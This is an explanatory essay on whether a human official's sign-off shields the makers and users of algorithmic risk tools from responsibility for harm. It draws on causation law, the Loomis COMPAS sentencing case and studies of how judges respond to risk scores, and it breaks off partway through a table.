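# Human sign-off as a defense against attributing harm to algorithmic recommendations

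## The claim and how to test it

Courts, police forces, insurers and armies now use the output of algorithms when making decisions about people, such as a risk score, a face match, a ranking of applicants or a proposed target. Any such output given to a human decision-maker counts as a recommendation. When harm follows, the organization that used the tool, or the firm that built it, often argues that the recommendation did not cause the outcome because a person made the final decision. This argument is the human sign-off defense.

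Suppose a city housing office buys a tool that rates rent-subsidy claims for fraud on a scale of 1 to 10. One tenant's claim scores 9. An official opens the file, reads for a few minutes and signs an order stopping the subsidy. The tenant falls behind on the rent and loses the apartment. Two months later, the office finds that the tool had recorded a stranger's wages under the tenant's name. The office and the firm that sold the tool both cite the official's signature in their defense.

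The serious version of this defense rests on three claims. First, only the official had legal authority to stop the payment; a high score could not stop it without the official. Second, the official had further information, because the file held the tenant's real pay slips and a phone call to the employer would have settled the matter. Third, the official was free to refuse, since colleagues had set high scores aside before and nobody had punished them. If all three claims are true, the 9 looks much like a neighbor's tip, a suspicion that a competent adult with better evidence chose to act on.

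### Three questions

Whether the defense succeeds depends on the question. A statistician may ask whether the recommendation changed the decision, meaning whether the official would have stopped the subsidy without the 9. A court may ask who is answerable for the decision. Someone who keeps a register of harms from AI must decide whether the event is an AI incident.

Defenders tend to move from "the official is answerable", which may well be true, to "the score caused nothing", which does not follow. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, avoid this error by separating causal responsibility from the duties of a role, legal liability and moral responsibility. In their scheme, something is causally responsible if it is a cause of the event, even if it is not the only cause or the most important one. An AI system can therefore be causally responsible, but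 they hold that it cannot be legally or morally responsible, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise.

A party can also be legally responsible for harm it did not cause. Antony Honoré, in the 2005 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, points out that causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. Employers, for example, are responsible for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work. The housing office therefore gains less from the defense than the firm does, because the official it blames is its own employee. The register's wording also matters, because a rule that covers events to which a system contributed would include the tenant's eviction more easily than a rule that covers only harm a system caused directly.

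### But-for cause and superseding cause

Lawyers in English-speaking countries usually analyze causation in two steps. The first is usually the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. It is by far the dominant test for this step, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry, *Causation in the Law*. The official's signature is clearly a but-for cause of the eviction. Whether the score is one too depends on facts that the story leaves open. An official who found the file suspicious anyway might have signed without the score of 9. But the same official might never have opened that file, out of several thousand, if the tool had not put it on top of the pile. In that case, the score is a but-for cause of the eviction even though it didn't affect how anyone read the evidence.

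The test gives odd results when a decision has more than one sufficient reason behind it. If two hunters shoot a third person at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed, neither shot was necessary, so under the test neither hunter caused the death. Honoré saw a similar difficulty with advice. People weigh many reasons that together are enough for a decision, and sometimes nobody can be sure that removing one would have changed it. Suppose the housing official also had an anonymous complaint that would have been enough on its own to stop the subsidy. Some theorists, including Honoré, count as a cause any necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. By that standard the 9 is a cause of the stopped subsidy even though it changed nothing. The legal philosopher John Gardner, in another encyclopedia article titled *Causation in the Law*, describes a drawback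 of this standard: a person who reminds a determined killer how much he hates his victim also counts as a cause. A defender who proves that the score made no difference has answered the question about influence but may still need to show that the score was not a cause of the harm.

The other step is to decide which causes carry legal responsibility, and this is where the defense fits best. A superseding cause is a later act or event that courts treat as ending an earlier actor's responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who sets explosives against a prison wall, knowing that the blast will kill the guard on the other side. The fuse goes out, but a stranger walks past and relights it for the pleasure of watching the bomb explode. Under the standard doctrine, the man who set the explosives did not legally cause the guard's death. In legal terms, the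 human sign-off defense is the claim that the official's approval is a superseding cause, as the stranger's act was.

The resemblance is partial. According to the same entry, a later human act breaks the chain only if the later actor is a responsible person, acts voluntarily, and does something that matters to the outcome. The housing official meets these conditions. But the later actor must also have a motive that the earlier actor did not supply, and must be highly culpable, usually by intending the harm or at least being reckless about it. Carelessness is not enough. The official signed at least partly because of the score of 9, and failing to check a pay slip is careless. Finally, neither threats nor legal duty can have forced the later actor to act. Whether the official meets that condition depends on how the office treats staff who ignore scores.

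### Free, deliberate and informed

The best-known theory behind these rules comes from H. L. A. Hart and Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959, revised 1985). They hold that a cause must at least be a necessary condition of the harm, or a necessary part of a sufficient set of conditions. Of the many conditions that meet this standard, they count only voluntary human acts and abnormal coincidences as causes, and they treat the rest, such as the oxygen in the room or the roads being open, as background. If a voluntary act or a coincidence comes between an earlier one and the harm, they treat the earlier one as background too.

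Hart and Honoré's view of predictability appears to support the defense. *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers, 2018) reports that they thought a "free deliberate and informed" act could break the causal connection even when the act was natural and probable. A firm could therefore admit that everyone expected officials to follow the score and still claim that the official alone caused the eviction. But Hart and Honoré's full formula also requires that the later actor intended to exploit the situation created by the earlier event. The official had no such intention and was trying to stop a fraud that had not happened.

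"Informed" is harder to define, and English criminal law is unsettled on it. In *Benjamin Field And The King* (2026), the Court of Appeal quashed Field's conviction for murdering Farquhar, who had died after taking a sedative with whisky. The prosecution's case was that Field had supplied the whisky and drunk it with him while secretly intending his death. The court ruled that this hidden intention did not prevent Farquhar's choice to drink from being free, deliberate and informed. It ordered a retrial, and gave the prosecution leave to appeal to the Supreme Court because an earlier panel had decided the point the other way. The ruling supports the argument that a later actor can be informed without knowing everything, but it gives less support where the missing fact concerns the very thing the person is acting on. Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky, but the housing official did not know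 that the 9 was based on another person's wages.

Critics say that Hart and Honoré based their principles on their own sense of ordinary speech and gave too little weight to legal policy. Summers accepts that they offered more assertion than evidence, but argues that experimental psychology supports their main principles. He reads the theory as an explanation of how judges reason, which leaves open whether they should reason that way.

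### When the later act was foreseeable

Civil courts are less generous to the earlier actor. Under section 447 of the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, a third person's negligent act is not a superseding cause if the earlier negligent actor should have realized that a third person might act that way. The Supreme Court of California has approved this rule. Deliberate wrongdoing does not always break the chain of causation either. Gardner cites the English case of Home Office v Dorset Yacht, in which young offenders in the government's custody damaged yachts. Such behavior from young offenders was rather predictable, and the government could be causally responsible for it. He suggests that the general pattern exists because people bear more of the risk for what they give others a reason to do, as a fraud score of 9 gives a reason to stop a payment, than for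 what they merely give others an opportunity to do.

Gardner also rejects the idea that assigning more causal responsibility to one party leaves less for the others. Under the common-law default, every substantial contributor is fully responsible. Proving that the official caused the eviction therefore adds the official to those responsible without clearing anyone else.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011) applies this thinking to a recommendation made by people. Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an army reservist. Two supervisors who resented his military duties accused him of breaking workplace rules, and a vice president with no such grudge read his personnel file and fired him. An appeals court sided with the hospital because the vice president had looked beyond the supervisors' word. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Scalia wrote that the final decision-maker's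 judgment was one proximate cause among several but not a superseding cause, which must have an independent origin and be unforeseeable. He also noted that under the hospital's rule, an employer could escape liability for bias in a personnel file by giving the file to an official isolated from the supervisors and having that official make the decision.

The hospital argued that an independent investigation, at least, should clear the employer, but the Court refused to make that a fixed rule. An investigation helps the employer if it leads to dismissal for reasons unrelated to the biased report. If the investigator takes the report into account without establishing that the dismissal was entirely justified apart from it, the report may remain a causal factor. The same distinction is useful for algorithms, where a reviewer needs independent corroboration, meaning evidence for the conclusion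 that does not itself derive from the recommendation. An official who rereads a file that the tool has already filled with the wrong person's wages is checking the file but has no such evidence. *Staub* does not settle liability for software, however, because it turned on supervisors who intended the firing, under a statute about military service, and a score has no intent.

A firm that sells a recommendation tool cannot easily argue that reliance on it was unforeseeable. The reason to buy the tool is that officials will decide differently, or faster, once they see the score. A firm that expects officials to follow the correct scores must also expect them to follow some of the wrong ones, because the two look alike on the screen.

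The firm has several possible replies, some of them good. It may have forbidden the use that caused the harm, as when a police department labels face matches "investigative lead only", so that a match may direct an inquiry but does not justify an arrest. The firm can then argue that it foresaw officials following up a score with a phone call. This argument has some force if people normally make the call and very little if the firm knows that they don't, because section 447 covers carelessness that the firm should have expected. The firm has a better reply if the official saw that the pay slips contradicted the score and signed anyway, because that is close to recklessness, and a reckless later act sometimes breaks the chain of causation. The firm may also deny that it was negligent. The California rule concerns earlier actors who were themselves negligent, so a firm that built the tool with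 care and was honest about the tool's errors may owe nothing, however predictable the signature was.

### Why agreement does not measure influence

All of this leaves the factual question open, and the figure that people most often reach for does not answer it. An agreement rate is the share of cases in which the human decision matches the recommendation. Influence is the difference between what people decide when they see the recommendation and what they would have decided without it. To estimate influence, investigators need similar staff who decide similar cases without seeing the tool's output, while the tool scores those cases in the background. Take two invented offices, each with 100 yes-or-no decisions in each group:

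| | Decisions matching the tool, staff who saw it | Decisions matching the tool, staff who never saw it | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 95 | 93 | 2 |
| Office B | 70 | 45 | 25 |

Office A's staff would have reached nearly all the same decisions without the tool, although their sign-off looks like a rubber stamp. The tool changed far more decisions in Office B, where staff departed from its recommendation in 30% of cases. A lawyer could still present that 30% override rate as proof of independent judgment.

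The net shift is only a lower bound on the number of decisions changed, because some may move away from the recommendation. An official who distrusts the tool may see a 9, look for reasons to doubt it, and approve a claim that would otherwise have failed. If *t* decisions moved toward the recommendation and *w* moved away, the net shift is *t* − *w* and the number changed is *t* + *w*. In Office A, only 7 decisions could have moved toward the tool, since the other 93 already matched, so between 2 and 12 changed in total. The same arithmetic gives a range of 25 to 85 for Office B.

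Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, use a simpler model. They give each judge a default decision, the one the judge would make with no tool. When the tool's advice differs from the default, the judge follows the advice with some probability, which they call responsiveness. The model assumes that no judge moves away from the tool's advice. Applied to the invented offices, it gives a responsiveness of 2 in 7 (about 29%) for Office A and 25 in 55 (about 45%) for Office B, which makes the gap between them much smaller. Office A's staff seldom disagree with the tool to begin with, and when they do, they give way more than a quarter of the time, so they are not especially stubborn. For someone like the tenant, whose pay slips contradicted the score, the rate of giving way in contested cases matters more than the average over all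 cases.

A comparison of groups also cannot identify which decisions changed. Of the 70 matching decisions in Office B, at least 25 and at most 55 would have gone differently without the tool. Because that range includes values below and above half, a civil court could not use it to decide whether the score more likely than not made the difference in a particular case. In Office A the share is at most 7 in 95, which supports the defense unless the case was plainly one of the contested ones.

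Even a good experiment could understate the tool's influence in full use if it shows the same official scores in only half of the cases. Raji and Liu argue that a person's responsiveness depends on how often the tool appears, how many high-risk warnings it gives and how many of its mistakes the person has seen. The official may ignore the scores during the trial for the sake of consistency, then come to rely on them once the office shows a score every time.

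### Evidence of reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. An official who follows an accurate tool after a reasonable look at the file may be deciding well, so reliance alone is not bias. An official who signs because the claim scored 9, without reading the pay slips, shows automation bias. So does one who approves a fraudulent claim because it scored 2, and that error is harder to find because the decision looks routine and the claimant has no reason to complain.

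Comparison groups are the best evidence of reliance, but an office that introduces a tool everywhere at once has no group working without it. Decisions made before the tool was introduced can serve as the comparison if the caseload and rules stayed much the same.

Review time is easier to get where the office's software logs when staff open and close a file. An official who signs off a forty-page file after ninety seconds did not use the further information that the strong version of the defense relies on. A long review proves less, because the official may have spent the time looking for support for the score.

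Override records can show that staff could refuse recommendations in practice, which helps the defense. A low override rate is ambiguous because, as Office A illustrates, staff may agree with the tool. The records are more informative when investigators look only at the recommendations that later proved wrong and count how many the staff caught.

Whether the official was really free to refuse depends partly on staff targets. A manager who demands written reasons for every override but none for agreement discourages refusal by making it more work. A daily quota of files can have the same effect, even if it doesn't mention the tool.

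The decision-maker's own account may include facts that no log contains, such as how the tenant behaved in an interview. But people have limited insight into what they would have done without the score. They also have an interest in the answer, since admitting reliance may mean admitting carelessness, and blaming the tool may be a way to escape blame. Notes written before the harm came to light deserve more weight than later testimony. The same difficulty applies to judges, as in State v. Loomis, where the sentencing judge said that a risk score had made no difference.

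## State v. Loomis: the judge who said the score changed nothing

In August 2013 a judge in La Crosse, Wisconsin, refused Eric Loomis probation, citing a computer-generated risk score as one reason. When Loomis challenged the sentence, the judge said he would have imposed the same one without the score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), accepted that statement and upheld the sentence. The case is useful for testing the human sign-off defense because the record contains both the judge's original reasons and his later account of how much the score mattered.

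### What COMPAS measured

The score came from COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The company Northpointe designed it to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose it as its statewide tool in 2012. Staff complete it using the offender's criminal file and an interview.

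*Algorithmic Injustice* (Freeman, 2016) reports that the questionnaire has 137 questions, on topics including criminal history, drug use, friends, schooling and attitudes to crime. The software ranks the result against a norm group of other offenders on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is the lowest tenth of the group. Northpointe's guide treats 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Because the number is a rank, a 10 does not mean that the person is certain, or even 90% likely, to commit another crime.

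The risk part of a COMPAS report is a chart with three bars, for pretrial, general and violent recidivism. Loomis scored as high risk on all three.

Northpointe keeps the formula secret but says in its guide that the risk scores depend largely on criminal history. The report on Loomis listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, which included 12 arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and at least five returns to custody while on parole. David Thompson, a forensic psychologist who testified for Loomis, said that the risk scores reflected only criminal history, current age and age at first offense. The state's lawyers, Schimel and Remington (2016), called this incorrect in *Brief of Plaintiff-Respondent* and listed other inputs, such as drug involvement and criminal associates. On either account, much of the score came from facts that the judge could already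 read in the file.

### The judge's statements

Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis said he had driven it only afterwards. In a plea deal he admitted two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. The other three charges, which concerned the shooting and the guns, were dismissed but "read in". A Wisconsin judge may increase a sentence because of read-in charges, up to the maximum for the crimes the defendant has admitted. The judge, Scott Horne, did not believe Loomis's account and sentenced him on the basis that he had at least been in the car during the shooting.

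Judge Horne received the COMPAS chart as an attachment to the presentence report, the background document that corrections staff prepare for the court. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant for choosing between prison and probation or setting the severity of a sentence. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that the high scores were factors in choosing the sentence.

Judge Horne sentenced Loomis to four years for fleeing and seven years for taking the car, to be served one after the other. Loomis was to spend six of the eleven years in prison and five under supervision. The maximum for the two crimes was seventeen and a half years.

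Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, and Judge Horne heard the request himself over two days, so he spoke about COMPAS on three occasions. The middle row of the table comes from the transcript as quoted in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* by Loomis's lawyer, Rosenberg (2015).

| Hearing | What Judge Horne said about COMPAS |
|---|---|
| Sentencing, August 2013 | He was ruling out probation because of the seriousness of the crime and because Loomis's history, his history on supervision and the risk tools suggested an "extremely high risk to re-offend" |
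| First hearing on the challenge, July 2014 | Judges "consistently get training" to use COMPAS in deciding between prison and community supervision |
| Second hearing on the challenge, January 2015 | Had the report never mentioned the tool, the sentence "would have been exactly the same" |

The opinion gives the sentencing remarks at paragraph 19 and the later denial at paragraph 106. It does not mention the remark about training, which makes the denial harder to believe. A judge who had been taught to use the score to choose between prison and supervision, and who cited it while making that choice, was probably doing what he had been taught. According to Schimel and Remington, Judge Horne also concluded at the January hearing that professional judgment and actuarial science together give the best sentencing results. If that is right, the score must improve some sentences, which it can do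 only by changing them. He may still have been correct that it did not change Loomis's.

### From "exactly the same" to "not determinative"

The state argued before Judge Horne that the score played no part, but it had dropped that argument by the time the case reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court. On appeal, Schimel and Remington wrote that the state "agrees that the circuit court did rely on COMPAS" and defended the score as one lawful factor among several.

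The court went further than the state had asked, finding at paragraph 105 that Judge Horne had mentioned the score but "essentially gave it little or no weight". It relied on his explanation from January 2015 that he had used COMPAS to corroborate conclusions he had reached on other grounds. The court found this consistent with the sentencing transcript, in which he had also discussed the gravity of the offense, Loomis's character and needs, and the protection of the public. It concluded at paragraph 109 that the score was "not determinative" of whether Loomis went to prison, for how long, or whether he could be supervised safely in the community.

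These findings differ in strength. If the sentence would have been exactly the same without the score, then the score had no influence at all, whereas a score that is not determinative can still have a good deal of influence. The court did not define "determinative", but at paragraph 9 it reasoned that the score was not determinative because Judge Horne had explained that other, independent factors supported his view.

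This reasoning can miss that a minor factor may still decide the sentence. Suppose a judge gives each defendant points and orders prison at 9 or more. One defendant gets 4 points for the seriousness of the crime, 4 for his record and 2 for a high risk score, which makes 10, so he goes to prison. Without the score he would have had 8 points and received probation. The score was the smallest of the three factors and could not have sent anyone to prison by itself, but it changed the outcome. If the threshold had been 8, the score would have changed nothing. The judge would give the same three reasons in both cases, so a reader of the transcript could not tell whether the score had changed the sentence.

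Real judges do not add up points, but the difficulty is the same. A crime and a record may be serious enough that no appeal court would object to prison, yet not enough to have persuaded this judge to impose it. The court had good evidence that the other factors could support Loomis's sentence, but only Judge Horne's word that he would have imposed it without the score.

### The rule for later cases

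In paragraph 88, the court said a sentencing judge may use COMPAS to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether an offender can be supervised safely and effectively in the community, and set the conditions of probation and supervision. In paragraph 98, it said a judge may not use the score to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be, and may not treat it as the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely.

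The permitted use is hard to separate from the forbidden one. For someone in Loomis's position, deciding that he could not be supervised safely in the community meant sending him to prison. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, said in ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) that, all else being equal, a high score makes a person much less likely to get the minimum sentence or avoid prison. If so, judges may find the court's instructions hard to follow even when they try.

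Two further duties support these limits. Under paragraph 99, the judge must explain the factors besides COMPAS that independently support the sentence. Under paragraph 100, any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must carry a written advisement, which sets out the limits on use and these cautions:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores.
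- The scores use group data, so they identify groups of high-risk offenders and not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet finished checking it on a Wisconsin population.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections decisions and not for sentencing.

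The duty to name other factors protects against a judge who would otherwise sentence by the chart alone, but it protects less against one who lets the chart decide a close case, because almost every criminal file contains something else to cite. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, would have required judges to discuss on the record the tool's strengths and weaknesses and its relevance to the particular sentence. That would at least give an appeal court some reasoning about the score to examine. She also admitted that her court had not understood COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and had received few answers, and over her dissent they had refused to let Northpointe file a brief.

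### Considering and relying

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack also agreed with the result but worried about the wording. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Court of Appeals certifies issues challenging use of COMPAS assessments at sentencing* (2015) reports that the lower appeal court had asked whether due process prohibits judges from "relying on" COMPAS. The majority answered that judges may "consider" it, and in places used the two terms interchangeably. By the dictionary definitions Roggensack used, to rely on something is to depend on it or place full confidence in it, while to consider it is to observe, contemplate or weigh it. She concluded that judges may lawfully consider COMPAS but violate due process if they rely on it for the sentence.

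The distinction between considering a score and relying on it is clear at the extremes. A judge who imposes whatever sentence the bars suggest is relying on them, and one who glances at them and puts them aside is not. But Roggensack's definition of considering includes weighing, and a factor with any weight will sometimes change the sentence. In the points example, the judge weighed the score with two larger factors, as Roggensack allows, but the decision to send the man to prison still depended on the score, which she forbids. If judges could weigh scores but never let one change a sentence, they would have no reason to look at them.

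Her reading of the record is also open to question. She wrote that Judge Horne had "merely mentioned" the assessment. But at sentencing he told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, then cited the risk tools again among his reasons for refusing probation.

The majority drew on *Malenchik v. State*, a 2010 decision in which the Indiana Supreme Court approved the use of two other risk tools. The Indiana court upheld the sentence because the scores only supplemented other evidence that independently supported it. It also said that scores are not meant to count as aggravating or mitigating circumstances or to set the total length of a sentence, though a judge may use them in deciding how the offender will serve it. This limit is easier to enforce than a ban on determinative use, because an appeal court can tell from a transcript whether a judge listed a score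 as an aggravating circumstance, but not how close the judge was to deciding the other way.

### Proving what was in the judge's mind

Loomis had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that Judge Horne relied on an improper factor (paragraph 31). According to Rosenberg's brief, the court had earlier interpreted that standard to mean that reliance must be "highly probable or reasonably certain". That is hard to prove about another person's reasoning when the person denies it. Judge Horne, who denied it, also ruled on Loomis's challenge to the sentence he had imposed.

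Rosenberg had a precedent against taking such denials at face value. In *State v. Travis* (2013), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ordered a new sentencing because a judge had wrongly believed that a mandatory minimum applied. It held that a judge's later claim not to have relied on bad information is not conclusive. A judge has relied on the information if the judge gave it "explicit attention" or "specific consideration", so that it formed part of the basis for the sentence. The court also quoted a federal ruling that once a judge has relied on inaccurate information, it is irrelevant that other information might have justified the sentence. By that standard, Judge Horne's remarks at sentencing look like reliance, and the other good reasons for the sentence would not have been grounds to uphold it.

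The *Loomis* majority cited *Travis* on other points but did not discuss this one. It might have reasoned that the *Travis* test did not apply, because the test covers information that the defendant has shown to be inaccurate, and Loomis had not shown that his score was. Rosenberg argued that Loomis could not show this because the formula was secret. The court answered that Loomis could check the questions and answers in the report and argue that other facts made the score wrong. If Loomis had proved both inaccuracy and reliance, the state would have had to prove that the error was harmless. Because the court found no error, the state never had to prove that the score made no difference.

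Something similar happened in another of Loomis's cases at the same 2013 hearing, when Judge Horne sentenced him over the sale of prescription pills and mistakenly said that his actions had led to a person's death. The state conceded that the judge had relied on false information, and the judge changed that sentence. Ordinary records can be used to check whether somebody died, but it is much harder to check whether somebody belongs in the top tenths of a norm group without the formula.

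Judge Horne described the score as corroboration, and said at the January hearing that the high scores "reinforced" the other factors. A judge whose view has been reinforced is more confident. The added confidence may change nothing if he already had no doubt, but it may also lead him to stop looking for an alternative to prison, or to add a year to a sentence he would have imposed anyway. Thompson, the defense expert, testified that a court can easily be "swayed by the ink" of the bar charts and give less thought to what is particular to the defendant (quoted in Rosenberg, 2016, *Reply Brief of Defendant-Appellant*).

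The added confidence was only partly justified, because the score drew largely on Loomis's criminal history, which the judge had already counted against him. But the arrests, the failures on supervision and the facts of the car chase would all have been in the file without COMPAS. This supports the sign-off defense, and it separates Judge Horne from an official who has only the tool's output to go on.

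### The case for believing the judge

Most of these criticisms have a reasonable answer. An appeal court works from a transcript and cannot rerun the sentencing, so it can review only the reasons the judge stated. Wisconsin law requires judges to explain their sentences so that appeal courts can review them, and it presumes that the judges acted reasonably. If every mention of a risk score led to a new hearing, judges would soon learn to read the scores without mentioning them, which would make their influence harder to detect.

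Loomis's lawyer also conceded at oral argument that he would not be challenging the sentence if it contained no reference to COMPAS (paragraph 103). The concession shows that the sentence was within the judge's lawful discretion, but not that the judge would have chosen it without the score. Loomis argued throughout that other good reasons for the sentence could not cure the error of considering the score.

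The record makes the judge's claim believable, at least about the decision to impose prison. Schimel and Remington list what he said at sentencing apart from the score. He described a fairly continuous history of serious crime, found that Loomis had not taken full responsibility, and called the offense extremely serious because the shooting could have killed someone. Many judges would have refused probation on those grounds. It is less certain that he would have set the terms at exactly four and seven years without the score, and seventeen months after the decision he would have had difficulty knowing that himself.

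A different judge could have provided better evidence by sentencing Loomis from the same papers with the COMPAS pages removed. That would have shown only what the second judge thought, not what Judge Horne would have done, but it would not have depended on Horne's memory while he was defending his own decision.

### A ruling on due process

*Loomis* is a decision about due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated his rights to be sentenced on accurate information, as an individual, and without regard to his gender, which the tool takes into account. The court rejected all three arguments. The finding that the score was not determinative helped show that the procedure was fair. Nobody disputed that the judge was answerable for the sentence. The court did not consider questions that would matter in a lawsuit for harm, such as whether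 Judge Horne's decision was a superseding cause of Loomis's imprisonment or whether Northpointe owed Loomis anything.

The company that now sells COMPAS, equivant, reads the decision as an endorsement. Its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* is subtitled "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing", though it also quotes the condition that judges observe the court's limitations and cautions.

A 2017 *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, *State v. Loomis*, argued that the written advisement was unlikely to make judges meaningfully more skeptical. The advisement mentions that studies have raised questions about race, but it does not name the studies or convey how serious the criticism is. ProPublica, for example, had found that COMPAS wrongly labeled Black defendants as future criminals at about twice the rate of white defendants, a finding that Northpointe disputed. A judge who is told to be careful,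 but not how wrong the tool might be, cannot know how far to discount the score. Most judges also lack the training to work it out, and many who had the training still couldn't because the formula is secret.

The comment's other objection concerns pressure on judges. Some states require risk assessments at sentencing, and prominent legal bodies endorse them, which suggests to judges that the tools are reliable. Scores may also influence judges through anchoring, the tendency to let an available figure pull later judgments towards it, even when the figure is poor evidence. A judge who sees a higher risk than expected may lengthen the sentence without realizing why. If scores affect judges this way, a judge's sincere statement that the score made no difference is weak evidence, because the judge would say the same whether or not it had. The comment suggested stricter measures, such as excluding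 tools with secret methods or limiting their use until more studies exist. Freeman similarly argued that the warnings gave defendants no real protection and called for a moratorium on COMPAS at sentencing.

There is some evidence that Wisconsin judges can disregard COMPAS scores. The Department of Corrections expects its own staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases. In *State v. Samsa* (2015), the defendant wanted the benefit of a low score, and the state's court of appeals upheld the sentencing judge's freedom to reject it. But that judge was harsher than the score suggested, which may be an easier choice than releasing someone with a high score.

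### After Wisconsin

Loomis then took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court, which asked the federal government for its views in March 2017 and on June 26 declined to hear the case. The refusal was not a ruling on the merits. The government had recommended against hearing the case in the *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed that May by Wall, Blanco and colleagues. They wrote that risk scores at sentencing raise new constitutional questions that might deserve the Court's attention in a future case, but that this was the wrong case, partly because any error was "likely harmless".

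The closest anyone in the litigation came to asking whether the score influenced the sentence was the question of harmless error, which is whether the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the error. Wall and colleagues based their answer mainly on Judge Horne's statement and the Wisconsin court's acceptance of it. They added that his emphasis on the crime and the criminal history was consistent with the statement. The same few sentences from the January 2015 hearing therefore supported the denial of a new hearing, the state court's finding and the federal government's advice.

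As of May 2017, Wall and colleagues knew of only one other state supreme court that had ruled on risk scores at sentencing. That was Indiana's, which decided *Malenchik* under state law. They knew of no other state supreme court or federal appeals court that had ruled on Loomis's due process arguments. The "not determinative" test was therefore similar to one other ruling but had no record of being adopted or rejected elsewhere. State legislatures had moved faster. Kentucky, for example, requires sentencing judges to consider the results of a risk assessment, so a defendant there can dispute the weight given to a score but will struggle to argue that the judge should not have considered it.

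Wall and colleagues also suggested that using a secret score to feed into a sentencing matrix or set a presumptive prison term might be unconstitutional, even if the use in *Loomis* was not. The rules would then specify the score's effect, so a judge could not plausibly say afterwards that the score had only confirmed what the rest of the file showed.

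## What judges do when they are shown a risk score

In the Loomis case, the claim that the score changed nothing depended on the judge's own account. Researchers with data on many cases can get better evidence by comparing decisions made with and without a score, or decisions where nearly identical scores led to different recommendations. Studies in Virginia, Wisconsin, Kentucky and a large mid-Atlantic city all found that recommendations changed some decisions and that judges often departed from the recommendations.

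### Felony sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s Virginia added two risk tools to its sentencing guidelines but still let judges choose the sentence. For people convicted of nonviolent felonies, the guidelines recommended keeping those with low scores out of jail or prison. For people convicted of sex offenses, a high score raised the top of the recommended sentencing range.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants whose scores were just above or below a cutoff. Such defendants are almost alike, so a difference in their sentences is probably due to the recommendation. Nonviolent offenders who barely qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their cutoff were 6 percentage points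 more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below it, and their sentences were 34% longer.

Judges diverted fewer than half of the people the nonviolent tool recommended for diversion, so a defender of the tool could truthfully say that judges ignored it much of the time. The defender could also have cited statewide totals. Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change and found no net effect on how many nonviolent offenders went to jail or prison, or for how long. But this was because low scorers received lighter sentences and high scorers heavier ones, and the two shifts cancelled out. There was no robust evidence that these changes reduced reoffending.

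The departures tended to favor young defendants. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Full compliance with the tool would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences by 53%. The actual increases were 4 percentage points and 12%. Judges therefore prevented most of the extra punishment that full compliance would have brought, which is a good argument for keeping a human in charge. But the remaining 4-point increase was still due to the tool, and leniency toward others did not help the young people who went to prison because of it.

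Discretion worked less well on race. Judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide increase in racial disparities, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence-length disparities. But disparities grew in the courts where the score had the most influence.

Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, which suggests that they did not find the scores very useful. The human sign-off defense is therefore more believable for later Virginia sentences than for earlier ones. It may also be more believable for people far from a cutoff, because the estimates come from people close to one. Someone with a spotless record, for example, might have stayed out of prison without any tool.

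### A randomized trial in Dane County

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner holds a short first hearing and can release the person on a signature bond (a promise to return to court, with no money down) or require cash bail. In 2017 the county introduced the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail.

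*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in which court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the commissioner a printout only when the case number was even. The commissioner always had a police affidavit about the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job, family or record.

The interim data cover 1,891 first hearings from the trial's first year. Commissioners ordered a signature bond in 705 of the 943 cases without the PSA and in 705 of the 948 cases with it. Imai and colleagues concluded that the PSA had little overall effect on decisions, although they saw signs that it made commissioners more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men.

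The same cases look different when sorted by what the PSA recommended. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published the counts behind this table:

| | PSA hidden from commissioner | PSA shown to commissioner |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail, all cases | 25% (238 of 943) | 26% (243 of 948) |
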